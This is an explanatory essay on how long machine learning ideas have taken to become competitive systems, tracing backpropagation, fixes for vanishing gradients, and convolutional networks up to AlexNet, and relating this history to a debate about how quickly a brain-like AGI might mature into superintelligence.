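# How long machine learning ideas take to become working systems, and what that implies for a brain-like breakthrough

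## The interval from idea to working system, and why its length is disputed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by adjusting itself to examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers stated some of its main methods decades before anyone used them to build a system that beat the alternatives, while other methods became dominant within a couple of years of publication. Maturation time is the interval from the first published statement of an idea to a system that matches or beats the best alternative on a task people care about.

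Much of the interest in maturation time comes from a hypothetical case in which someone works out how the human brain learns and uses those principles to build a machine with human-level general ability, or brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). Building it might take months after the insight, or a decade or more of tinkering. The closest available evidence is how long earlier machine learning ideas took to become working systems, and interpreting that evidence requires a few terms.

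### One small network

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. The standard small example is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A network with only input and output units cannot compute it. The output unit switches on when its total exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

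*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) solved the problem by adding one unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. When one input is active, the output unit receives a total of 1, which exceeds its threshold of 0.5, so it switches on. When both are active, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. The network's architecture is the fixed plan of which units exist and how they connect.

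A person can pick the weights of a network this small by hand, but larger networks need training, usually by gradient descent, which measures the error on the examples and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work with a unit that jumps from off to on, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. With that curve and the weights above, the network's output for two active inputs is about 0.56, when it should be 0. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and working back along the connections. Here, one step lowers the two direct weights from 1 to about 0.86, lowers the −2 to about −2.09 and raises the weights into the hidden unit to about 1.07, and each of these changes moves the output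 towards 0.

The learning rate is the size of the step. The learning rate and the number of hidden units are hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training. A training run takes a network from its initial weights to the finished system. In *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks* (2016), an XOR network with three hidden units and a learning rate of 1.0 needed 2,182 presentations of the input patterns, or about 545 passes through the four cases.

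Initialisation sets a network's weights before training starts, usually at random, and can decide whether training works at all. Gradient descent makes only small changes that reduce the error, so it can stop in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported from their simulations that this rarely mattered in practice. But *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) proves that, on a task derived from XOR, the smallest network it considers ends in a local minimum from at least three in four random starts. This happens because no unit initially responds to one of the patterns, and none learns to during training.

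Tuning is the search for hyperparameters and small architectural changes that make a known idea work well. Trying five learning rates with four hidden-layer sizes, and ten random starts for each combination, takes 200 training runs. For a problem as small as XOR, these runs take very little compute. But training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, just once took 32 specialised chips a week and cost about $43,000, according to figures from the engineer Andrej Karpathy that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At that rate, 200 runs would have cost $8.6 million and taken the same chips almost four years.

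### Where the clock starts and stops

The definition of maturation time is hard to apply because the date an idea began can be disputed. Backpropagation has at least three defensible starting dates. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the efficient form of the calculation in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, the thesis was in Finnish and he never published it, so it is unclear whether it counts under a definition that starts from publication. Paul Werbos, by his own account, had the method in 1971 but could not get it into print until around 1982. Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982, unaware of either man's work, and the 1986 paper he wrote with Hinton and Williams made it famous.

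The neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, a persistent critic of how his field assigns credit, separates these events in much the same way. His *Who invented backpropagation?* dates the method's first application to neural networks to 1981 and credits the 1986 paper with popularising it. As the textbook *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2018) remarks, the date of an invention is often not the date when machine learning took it up.

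The end of the interval depends just as much on definition. It could be the first demonstration that an idea works at all, or a competitive system that equals or beats the best rival on a recognised task. It could also be wide use, which comes later still, if at all. The 2016 XOR experiment was a first demonstration but not a competitive system. Its new training scheme needed 311 presentations where backpropagation needed 2,182, but the test used only four patterns, and according to the write-up the gap would probably shrink with a larger output layer.

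A reasonable date for the first demonstration of backpropagation is 1986. *Artificial Neural Networks*, a standard textbook chapter by Mitchell (1997), already listed successes in interpreting visual scenes, recognising speech and controlling robots. Yet Byrnes, in another essay, describes all of deep learning (training networks with many layers) as a backwater as late as 2012. The table gives the interval in years for each pair of dates.

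| Start | First demonstration (1986) | Textbook successes (1997) | End of the backwater years (after 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa's thesis (1970) | 16 | 27 | more than 42 |
| Werbos in print (about 1982) | 4 | 15 | more than 30 |
| The paper that made the method known (1986) | 0 | 11 | more than 26 |

Backpropagation can look like a quick success or like forty years of neglect, depending on which dates are chosen. Medicine has the same problem despite having far more data. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of the lag between health research and its use. Three estimates put the lag at 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process, and only one study in the review measured the lag through to implementation.

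### Ideas with no end date

Some ideas have a start date but no end date, which is a worse problem than choosing the dates. Historians of machine learning start from successful methods and work backwards, so the average interval leaves out ideas that never produced a competitive system.

The medical review contains both ways of counting. One study traced papers with more than a thousand citations back to the first description of the treatment and found a typical lag of 24 years, but its design excluded failures. Another followed the projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee approved in 1979–1981. The lags to publication that Morris and colleagues took from this second study include an entry of infinity for studies with negative or inconclusive results.

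No one has a list of every machine learning idea from, say, 1990 to follow forward. Such a list would include ideas like probabilistic programming, which lets programmers write statistical models as ordinary code. Byrnes describes it as a field that most people ignore, with a few benchmark wins, some niche commercial uses and enthusiastic boosters. The dates don't show whether it has failed or is twenty years into a long maturation.

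Averages that leave out ideas that never worked make new ideas look more promising than they are. A second bias probably makes the interval look longer than it is, because long neglect makes a good story, while an idea that worked within six months seldom gets a history of its own. The first bias matters somewhat less for a brain-like algorithm, because the human brain already shows that some algorithm of this kind works. The open question is how long the work takes if it succeeds.

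### Two expectations about a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a brain-like learning algorithm to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with very little research, which he guesses at 30 person-years or less. Superintelligence here means a system that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, because the brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome and that one design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rocket ships. In an earlier essay, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he describes most of the brain as a learning system with innate architecture, innate hyperparameters and random starting values. To compare it with the XOR network, evolution supplied the plan and the settings, and each childhood is a training run. He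 also argues that language models are useful early because they get their abilities by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like learner would have to develop human understanding from scratch. Any obstacle to superintelligence would then also have kept the learner from being useful, so there would be little left to fix once it was useful.

Others expect a long series of improvements, as happened with language models. Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that although thirty pages could convey the core of a modern language model, developing it took many years of research. He expects any new method to appear first in a weaker, less efficient version, which people will combine with language models and imitation to get value from it early. The most striking evidence for this side is an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train AI 22,000-fold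 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this reduction they could trace to particular inventions. The key inventions explained less than a factor of ten in their small-scale experiments, and they estimated that the other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten. Byrnes takes this as support for his view that a field gets near its ceiling quickly once it has the right idea, though he adds that analogies from language models are not strong evidence either way.

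A long maturation time would not by itself refute Byrnes. He grants that developing a new method until it is relevant takes a lot of work, and points out that people have spent decades trying to understand the cortex, the brain's outer layer. His claim is about the time after the first impressive result. Testing it requires knowing how many years came before that result and how many came after, which the total time from first paper to final success doesn't show.

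The length of the last stage also determines how much warning the world would get. If it is short, then shortly before the algorithm becomes superintelligent, it will seem about as important as probabilistic programming does now. Byrnes concludes that researchers must work out their safety methods and test procedures while the algorithm is still good only for toy demonstrations. If the last stage is long, flawed versions will be in use for years, and developers and governments can learn from their failures while the stakes are lower.

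### Why ideas wait

Histories of neural networks offer at least seven explanations for a delay, and several can act at once.

- A component is missing. As Rumelhart and colleagues recount, Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a hidden layer could solve problems like XOR, but the field had no training rule for hidden units as dependable as the one for networks without them.
- The starting weights are bad, so that a sound architecture fails in training and looks like a poor idea.
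- The hardware is too slow. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber notes that the networks of 1986 ran on computers 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds a subtler effect: many improvements to language models gain more over older methods as the amount of computation grows, so a small test can miss their value.
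- Data are scarce. XOR has four examples and needs no more, but a network that recognises objects in photographs needs a great many, and someone has to collect and label them.
- Nobody has written efficient software. Byrnes guesses that careful engineering can make a slapdash first implementation some twenty times faster on the same chips.
- An established rival is ahead. Around 2000 many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, a method with tidier mathematics whose training does not get stuck in local minima. A newcomer has to beat the rival's latest version, with all its years of tuning.
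- Few people are paying attention. Werbos spent about a decade trying to publish. The opposite case is the COVID-19 vaccine: *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* takes up the question of why 17 months might be enough where 17 years is the usual figure.

These causes of delay do not apply equally to a new idea. Byrnes points out that the five years from the first large language models to GPT-4 included building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts, and both would already exist for a successor. A wait for faster chips in 1990 is therefore poor evidence of how long an algorithm invented now would take to work. But a missing component or a bad initialisation can delay any new method, however many chips are available.

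## Backpropagation: a known algorithm that could not yet train deep networks

Most of these causes of delay affected backpropagation. Several people had worked out the calculation by 1982, but networks with many layers were nearly untrainable until about 2010. Slow computers and small datasets explain much of the delay. The rest came from two choices that look trivial in hindsight: how large to make the random starting weights, and which function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

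### The calculation on three layers

Even a chain of three layers with one unit each shows the trouble with depth. Suppose all three weights start at 1, and the input and target output are both 1. Each unit applies the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) to its weighted input z.

1. The forward pass computes the output. The first unit produces σ(1) = 0.731, the second σ(0.731) = 0.675 and the third σ(0.675) = 0.663.
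2. The error is half the squared difference from the target, ½(1 − 0.663)² = 0.057. It changes with the output at a rate of 0.663 − 1 = −0.337, so a higher output would reduce it.
3. The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the effect of a change along a chain is the product of the effects at each link. At a unit with output a, the slope of the S-curve is a(1 − a). For the third unit that is 0.224, which gives an error signal of −0.337 × 0.224 = −0.075. Multiplying this by the connecting weight (1) and the second unit's slope (0.219) gives −0.0165. Multiplying again, by 1 and the first unit's slope (0.197), gives −0.0033.
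4. The gradient for each weight is the error signal at the unit it feeds, times the signal that came in along it. From the last weight to the first, the gradients are −0.051, −0.012 and −0.003. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 1.051, 1.012 and 1.003, and the output rises from 0.663 to 0.671.

In a wider network, a unit that feeds several others adds up the error signals that come back from all of them.

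Without backpropagation, one could estimate the gradients by changing one weight at a time and running the network again to see how the error changes. A network with a million weights would then need a million and one forward passes for each update, whereas backpropagation gets all the gradients from one backward pass. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes a 1982 remark by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone, however many variables there are. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward pass.

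### Who found it, and what for

Mathematicians call the calculation the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Griewank, who works on it, counts many independent discoveries, most of them by people with no interest in neural networks. The table lists some of these discoveries along with the work on neural networks.

| Date | Who | What they wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| About 1965 | Ostrowski | Models of chemical processes |
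| 1970 | Linnainmaa | Estimating how rounding errors build up in a long calculation |
| 1974 and 1982 | Werbos | A thesis with a preliminary discussion of neural networks, then a paper applying the method to them |
| 1980 | Speelpenning | Generating efficient program code for differential equations |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Training hidden units |
| 1987 | Griewank | Answering a colleague who asked for a function whose gradient costs far more than the function |

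Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He published some of the results in English in 1976 but did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients, and they drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Linnainmaa with backpropagation. He describes the work of Rumelhart and his co-authors as an experimental analysis of a known method, which was possible because computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his own group's work features prominently in his history. *backstory of backpropagation* gives Linnainmaa less credit, saying that he "has priority but no paternity" because his work did not influence neural network research. Hinton doesn't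 claim to have invented the algorithm, and according to Synced (2020), he wrote that press reports crediting him with it were "completely wrong".

The dispute is mostly about credit. Whoever deserves it, deep networks did not follow for another two decades after 1986, so something other than the algorithm was missing in those years.

### Why depth defeated it

In the three-layer example, the last weight moved almost sixteen times as far as the first. The error signal shrinks at every layer because the slope of the S-curve never exceeds 0.25. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed this problem, now called vanishing gradients, in his 1991 diploma thesis.

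As the signal travels back, each layer multiplies it by slope times weight. If that factor is 0.9 at each of 50 layers, the first layer receives 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of the original signal. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows to about 117 times its original size, and the first layers take enormous, useless steps. With weights of 1 and the S-curve at its steepest, ten layers cut the signal to about a millionth.

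Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* explains why two obvious remedies fail. A weight above 4 could in principle offset the slope of 0.25, but large weights push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate enlarges all the steps by the same factor, so the early layers still learn far more slowly than the late ones.

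The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in at the next time step. Training such a network on a 100-step sequence amounts to training 100 layers that share the same weights. In one of Hochreiter's test tasks, the network had to reproduce the first symbol of a sequence at the end. A standard gradient method solved the task in up to 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps. With a gap of 10 steps, it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences.

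Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reduced the problem to a single recurrent unit that had to remember one bit. The unit received its signal in the first three steps and random noise after that. Training usually failed on long sequences, although weights that solve the task exist. Their theorems explain why. To hold a bit safely, a unit must damp small disturbances, or noise will eventually erase the bit. But the gradient measures how much a small early change affects the result, so damping disturbances also shrinks the gradient. The failure in recurrent networks of this kind was therefore not just due to poorly chosen settings.

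Exploding gradients are easier to handle than vanishing ones. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposed scaling the whole gradient down whenever its length exceeds a fixed threshold. Vanishing gradients in recurrent networks required a change of architecture, the LSTM, while simpler fixes were enough for ordinary deep networks.

### The repairs, 2006 to 2015

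The first repair to attract wide attention avoided sending an error signal through many untrained layers. In layer-wise pretraining, which Hinton and his colleagues introduced in 2006, each layer learns to model its own input before backpropagation starts. The layer computes its hidden units from the data, reconstructs the data from those hidden units, and then computes the hidden units again. The weight between input unit i and hidden unit j changes by

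Δw = ε(⟨v_i h_j⟩ on the data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩ on the reconstruction),

where ε is the learning rate and the angle brackets are the average of the product of the two units' values. The researcher then freezes that layer and uses its outputs as the data for the next one. This stage needs no labels. Backpropagation comes in at the end, to adjust weights that are already sensible.

*To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (Hinton, 2006) presented hybrid methods of this kind as efficient in networks with many layers and millions of connections. Three years later, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used pretraining on TIMIT, a standard speech recognition test, and got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong. The previous best result, 24.4%, had required averaging several models. These figures come from Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*.

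Pretraining soon turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. Schmidhuber, who had used a form of it on recurrent networks in 1991, recounts that in 2010 his postdoc Dan Ciresan trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics chips and set a record on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. In slides from 2014 or later, Hinton concedes that training works without pretraining, but he still recommends it when labelled examples are scarce compared with the number of weights.

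Also in 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio examined the starting weights. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight with variance w, the variance of its total is n × w times that of the inputs, so the signal keeps its size on the way forward if n × w = 1. A common rule at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). The signal's variance therefore fell by a factor of three at every layer, and after five layers it was 1/243 of its original value. The same calculation applies to the backward signal, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised with w = 2/(n_in + n_out). This change cut the error of a network with five hidden layers from about 27% to about 16% on images of simple shapes, but made little difference on handwritten digits.

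The curve itself could also be replaced with a simpler function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope is 1 for any positive total and 0 otherwise. An active unit with a weight of 1 therefore passes the error signal back undiminished. Schmidhuber traces the unit to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969, more than forty years before it became common in deep learning. Vinod Nair and Hinton revived it in 2010. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that deep networks of ReLUs did as well without pretraining as with it when labelled data were plentiful. AlexNet, the image recogniser that made deep learning famous in 2012, used ReLUs in every hidden layer.

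Glorot and Bengio's formula was slightly wrong for ReLUs. On average, a ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, which halves the mean square of the signal. With their formula and layers of equal width, the mean square shrinks by a factor of about a billion over 30 layers. In 2015 Kaiming He and his colleagues corrected for this by setting the variance of the starting weights to w = 2/n_in. Their 30-layer network learned with the new rule and made no progress with the old one, though the two variances differed only by a factor of two.

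Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy published the same year, keeps the signal in range throughout training as well as at the start. For each small batch of examples it takes a unit's total z, subtracts the batch mean μ, divides by the standard deviation s, and applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

γ(z − μ)/s + β.

With it, they matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps.

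### Overlooked details or missing hardware

Hinton's own explanation changed along the way. Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk from the pretraining period, blamed a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of optimising the weights, and offered pretraining as the answer to both. His later slides say of backpropagation in 1986 that "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed", and give four reasons instead:

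- the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small;
- the computers were millions of times too slow;
- the starting weights were badly chosen;
- the units used the wrong type of nonlinearity (the S-curve).

This list is one participant's judgement in hindsight, and no experiment behind it separated the effects of the four causes. But researchers in 1986 could have changed the starting weights, while they could not have bought a computer a million times faster, and these two kinds of cause have very different implications for a new algorithm.

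One reading of this history is that a sound idea can be held up for decades by small missing details that are already within reach. Glorot and Bengio's rule follows from a few lines of algebra about variances, which a reader of Hochreiter's thesis could have done in 1991. The ReLU had been in print since 1969. Neither needed new hardware, yet the repairs came in 2010, 24 years after the 1986 paper.

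The sequence of results instead suggests that researchers found the details quickly once they had a reason to look and machines to test them on. Ciresan's 2010 record came mainly from faster computing. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, a given budget bought about 60,000 times as much of it in 2010 as in 1986. The extra speed made it practical to run enough slow training steps for the networks of the day, though it did not cure the vanishing gradient. Wikipedia's *Vanishing gradient problem* quotes Schmidhuber's remark that it "does not really overcome the problem in a fundamental way". The main fixes then all arrived within nine years, and the first competitive result on speech came three years after the pretraining work of 2006.

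The second reading fits better. With good starting weights, researchers in 1991 could have trained deep networks, but their datasets were too small and their machines too slow for those networks to beat simpler methods on most tasks. Slow machines also made it hard to find the best starting rule, since comparing rules means training many networks, and a rule that matters at 30 layers makes little difference at two. But hardware doesn't explain why researchers misdiagnosed the problem. According to Hinton's slides, people in machine learning had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s because it seemed unable to make good use of several hidden layers. That looked like a limit of the method, so few people looked for a bad setting.

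A brain-like algorithm could likewise fail at first for a trivial reason that its critics, and perhaps its inventors, mistake for a fundamental one. Backpropagation's history suggests that such an algorithm can be neglected for decades, then repaired within a few years once a first success attracts more researchers. This is consistent with Byrnes's distinction between the long obscure period and the short one after the first impressive result. But backpropagation took three years to go from revival to a competitive system, which is already longer than the burst of work he expects, and the repairs that followed took another six.

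### Backpropagation in 2026

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2016), a summary of a survey by Schmidhuber, described backpropagation as still the central learning algorithm for neural networks in 2014. This remains true of the large language models of 2026, whose developers use it to compute gradients both when the models learn from text and when they learn from rewards. The developers also use updated forms of the earlier repairs: careful starting weights, smoother relatives of the ReLU, and normalisation inside every layer. To save memory, many store only some of the intermediate values and recompute the rest during the backward pass. According to Griewank, Ostrowski's group had already suggested this compromise.

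The biggest practical change since 1986 is that researchers no longer derive the backward pass by hand. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard software packages, automatically apply the reverse mode to whatever forward calculation a researcher writes. Someone with a new architecture can therefore start training it the same day, if it learns by gradient descent. Someone who invented a brain-like learning rule that doesn't use gradients would have to write that part of the software, and make it fast, before finding out whether the idea works at scale.

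## Convolutional networks: the wait for computing power and labelled images

Convolutional networks were one kind of network with several layers that plain backpropagation could train in the 1980s. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they have few weights to learn. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcodes, but it was another 23 years before one won the main contest on photographs. Because the training method already worked, the difficulty of training several layers explains little of that wait. Convolutional networks are therefore a cleaner test of two other causes on Hinton's list, slow computers and small datasets.

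### How sharing weights works

Suppose a row of pixels reads 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, where the 1s are a pen stroke. A filter with two weights, −1 and +1, starts at the left end and moves along one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies the two pixels under it by its weights and adds the products. Its outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the left edge of the stroke and the −1 the right edge. If the stroke moves, the outputs move with it, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate edge detector for every position.

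Pooling then summarises neighbouring outputs. Keeping the larger value of each pair gives 1, 0, 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the left, the filter's outputs become 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, but the pooled result is still 1, 0, 0. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right would change the pooled result, so pooling makes the network tolerant of some shifts but not all.

The saving in weights is large even in a small network. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described LeNet-5, a digit reader that takes an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Its first layer slides six filters of 5 × 5 weights over the image, and each filter fills a map of 28 × 28 units, for 4,704 units in total. Each unit also adds an adjustable constant, which accounts for the +1 in these counts:

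| Design of the first layer | Calculation | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every pixel | 4,704 × (1,024 + 1) | 4,821,600 |
| Every unit connects to its own 5 × 5 patch | 4,704 × (25 + 1) | 122,304 |
| Units in the same map also share their weights | 6 × (25 + 1) | 156 |

Backpropagation still computes a gradient for each of the 122,304 connections, then adds up the gradients of those that share a weight. With fewer weights, the network needs fewer examples to perform as well on new images as on its training images.

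### From the Neocognitron to a cheque reader

This layout goes back to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. He alternated layers that detect local features with layers that blur their exact position, an arrangement inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex. According to course notes from UOIT, a Canadian university, the Neocognitron could recognise handwritten characters. But LeCun and colleagues point out that Fukushima had no procedure like backpropagation for training all the layers together to produce the right answer.

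LeCun's 1989 network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, it misread 5% of the test digits. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reported an error of 1% when the system set aside about 9% of the digits as doubtful. A post office can pass those digits to a person.

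LeNet-5 followed in 1998, with about 60,000 weights and 60,000 training images. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when its developers added randomly distorted copies of the training images. Banks used it to read millions of cheques. Its developers said they had not considered a network this complex in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had.

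By the definition of maturation time used here, convolutional networks were competitive on digits within 9 to 18 years of the Neocognitron, but their lead was small. The best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8%, against 0.7% for a committee of three convolutional networks, and LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1 points. The support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if the pixels in every image had been scrambled in the same way. It needed far more computation to read a digit, but anyone who compared only accuracy on this task had little reason to expect convolutional networks to do much better on harder ones.

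### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, which suits a network that applies the same filter at thousands of positions. Before the chipmaker NVIDIA released its programming language CUDA in 2007, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) reported a record low error of 0.35% on MNIST, the digit benchmark that LeNet-5's developers had built. Their network was fully connected rather than convolutional and had 12 million weights. They trained it for 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran the training calculation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. They applied new distortions to the training images on every pass, so the network almost never received the same image twice. They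 concluded that hardware progress might matter more than advances in algorithms and software.

A year later the same group moved to convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). They used much of the 1998 method, including the S-shaped function in each unit, random starting weights, and plain gradient descent on one image at a time. The main change in architecture was max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region where LeNet-5 had taken an average. For the largest networks, one pass through the data took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on an ordinary processor. The networks matched the record error of 0.35% on MNIST and set new records on two sets of object images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the error was 19.51%, against 20.40%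 for the previous best method.

By early 2012 the group had beaten people at one task, recognising traffic signs. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the outputs of 25 networks and misclassified 0.54% of the signs, half the human error rate. They also trained on nearly a million images of Chinese characters, which they said would have taken more than a year without their GPU code.

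### ImageNet and AlexNet

All these benchmarks used small images, and most had few classes. Until shortly before 2012, labelled sets of object photographs held tens of thousands of images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009, grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. They took the images from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses.

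Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images reached 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

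Much had changed between the earlier networks and AlexNet. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that training AlexNet took 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). The other two computation figures come from applying the same formula to the older networks.

| | Postcode reader (1989) | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
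|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Weights | 9,760 | about 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training computation (FLOP) | about 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 3 × 10¹² | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hardware | a workstation | one 200 MHz processor | two graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |

Researchers chose networks they could train in a few days, so training time hardly changed and hardware limited the size of the networks. At LeNet-5's training speed, AlexNet would have taken roughly 1,500 years to train. Better code might have cut that to about 150 years, which would still have been far too long.

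AlexNet also needed methods that LeNet-5 lacked. Each label picks one of 1,000 classes and so carries about 10 bits of information, which gives 12 million bits from 1.2 million images to pin down 60 million weights. In contest slides with the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote that the network "overfits a lot", meaning that it fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. They used two remedies:

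- Augmentation makes extra training images by altering the existing ones. They trained on random crops and mirror images, and without these they would have had to use much smaller networks. LeNet-5's developers had already used distorted copies in 1998.
- Dropout switches off each unit with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. They applied it to two of the three fully connected layers, and it roughly doubled the number of steps that training needed.

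Rectified linear units made training faster. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network that used them reached 25% training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

### What ideas alone could have done

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy separated the effect of new ideas from that of computing power by rebuilding the 1989 postcode reader with modern software. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and used the same number of images as in 1989. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the three days it took in 1989. He then changed the method step by step while keeping the network the same size. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

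| Method | Test error, 7,291 images | Test error, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern error measure for choosing between classes | 4.38% | – |
| Modern form of gradient descent (AdamW) | 3.59% | – |
| Random shifts of one pixel, with more passes | 2.19% | – |
| Dropout and rectified linear units, with more passes | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the error by about 60% on the same data. The 1989 methods, given seven times more data, cut it by a third. The largest single gain came from shifting the images by one pixel, which researchers could have done in 1989. Replacing the S-shaped units with rectified linear ones made little difference by itself, as expected in such a shallow network.

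Using all the better methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy judged that further gains would have required a larger network and therefore a more powerful computer. LeNet-5's developers had already found that larger networks made fewer errors. With 60,000 training digits, the error rate fell from 1.7% with about 2,600 weights to 1.1% with 17,000 weights and 0.95% with 60,000 weights, although the smallest network also used coarser images.

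### Whether the methods of 1998 would have won in 2012

The researchers involved mostly attribute the delay to hardware and data. In a prologue and epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, AlexNet's developers wrote that deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. LeCun (2019) likewise writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that hardware and software have greatly influenced the field's progress. If they are right, a network built with 1998 methods should have won the 2012 contest on 2012 hardware. None of these teams ran that experiment, but their results allow a rough estimate of how such a network would have done.

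Training time would not have ruled out a network with S-shaped units and no dropout. If S-shaped units slowed training sixfold on ImageNet, as they did on CIFAR-10, and leaving out dropout halved the number of steps, training would have taken two or three weeks on the same two cards.

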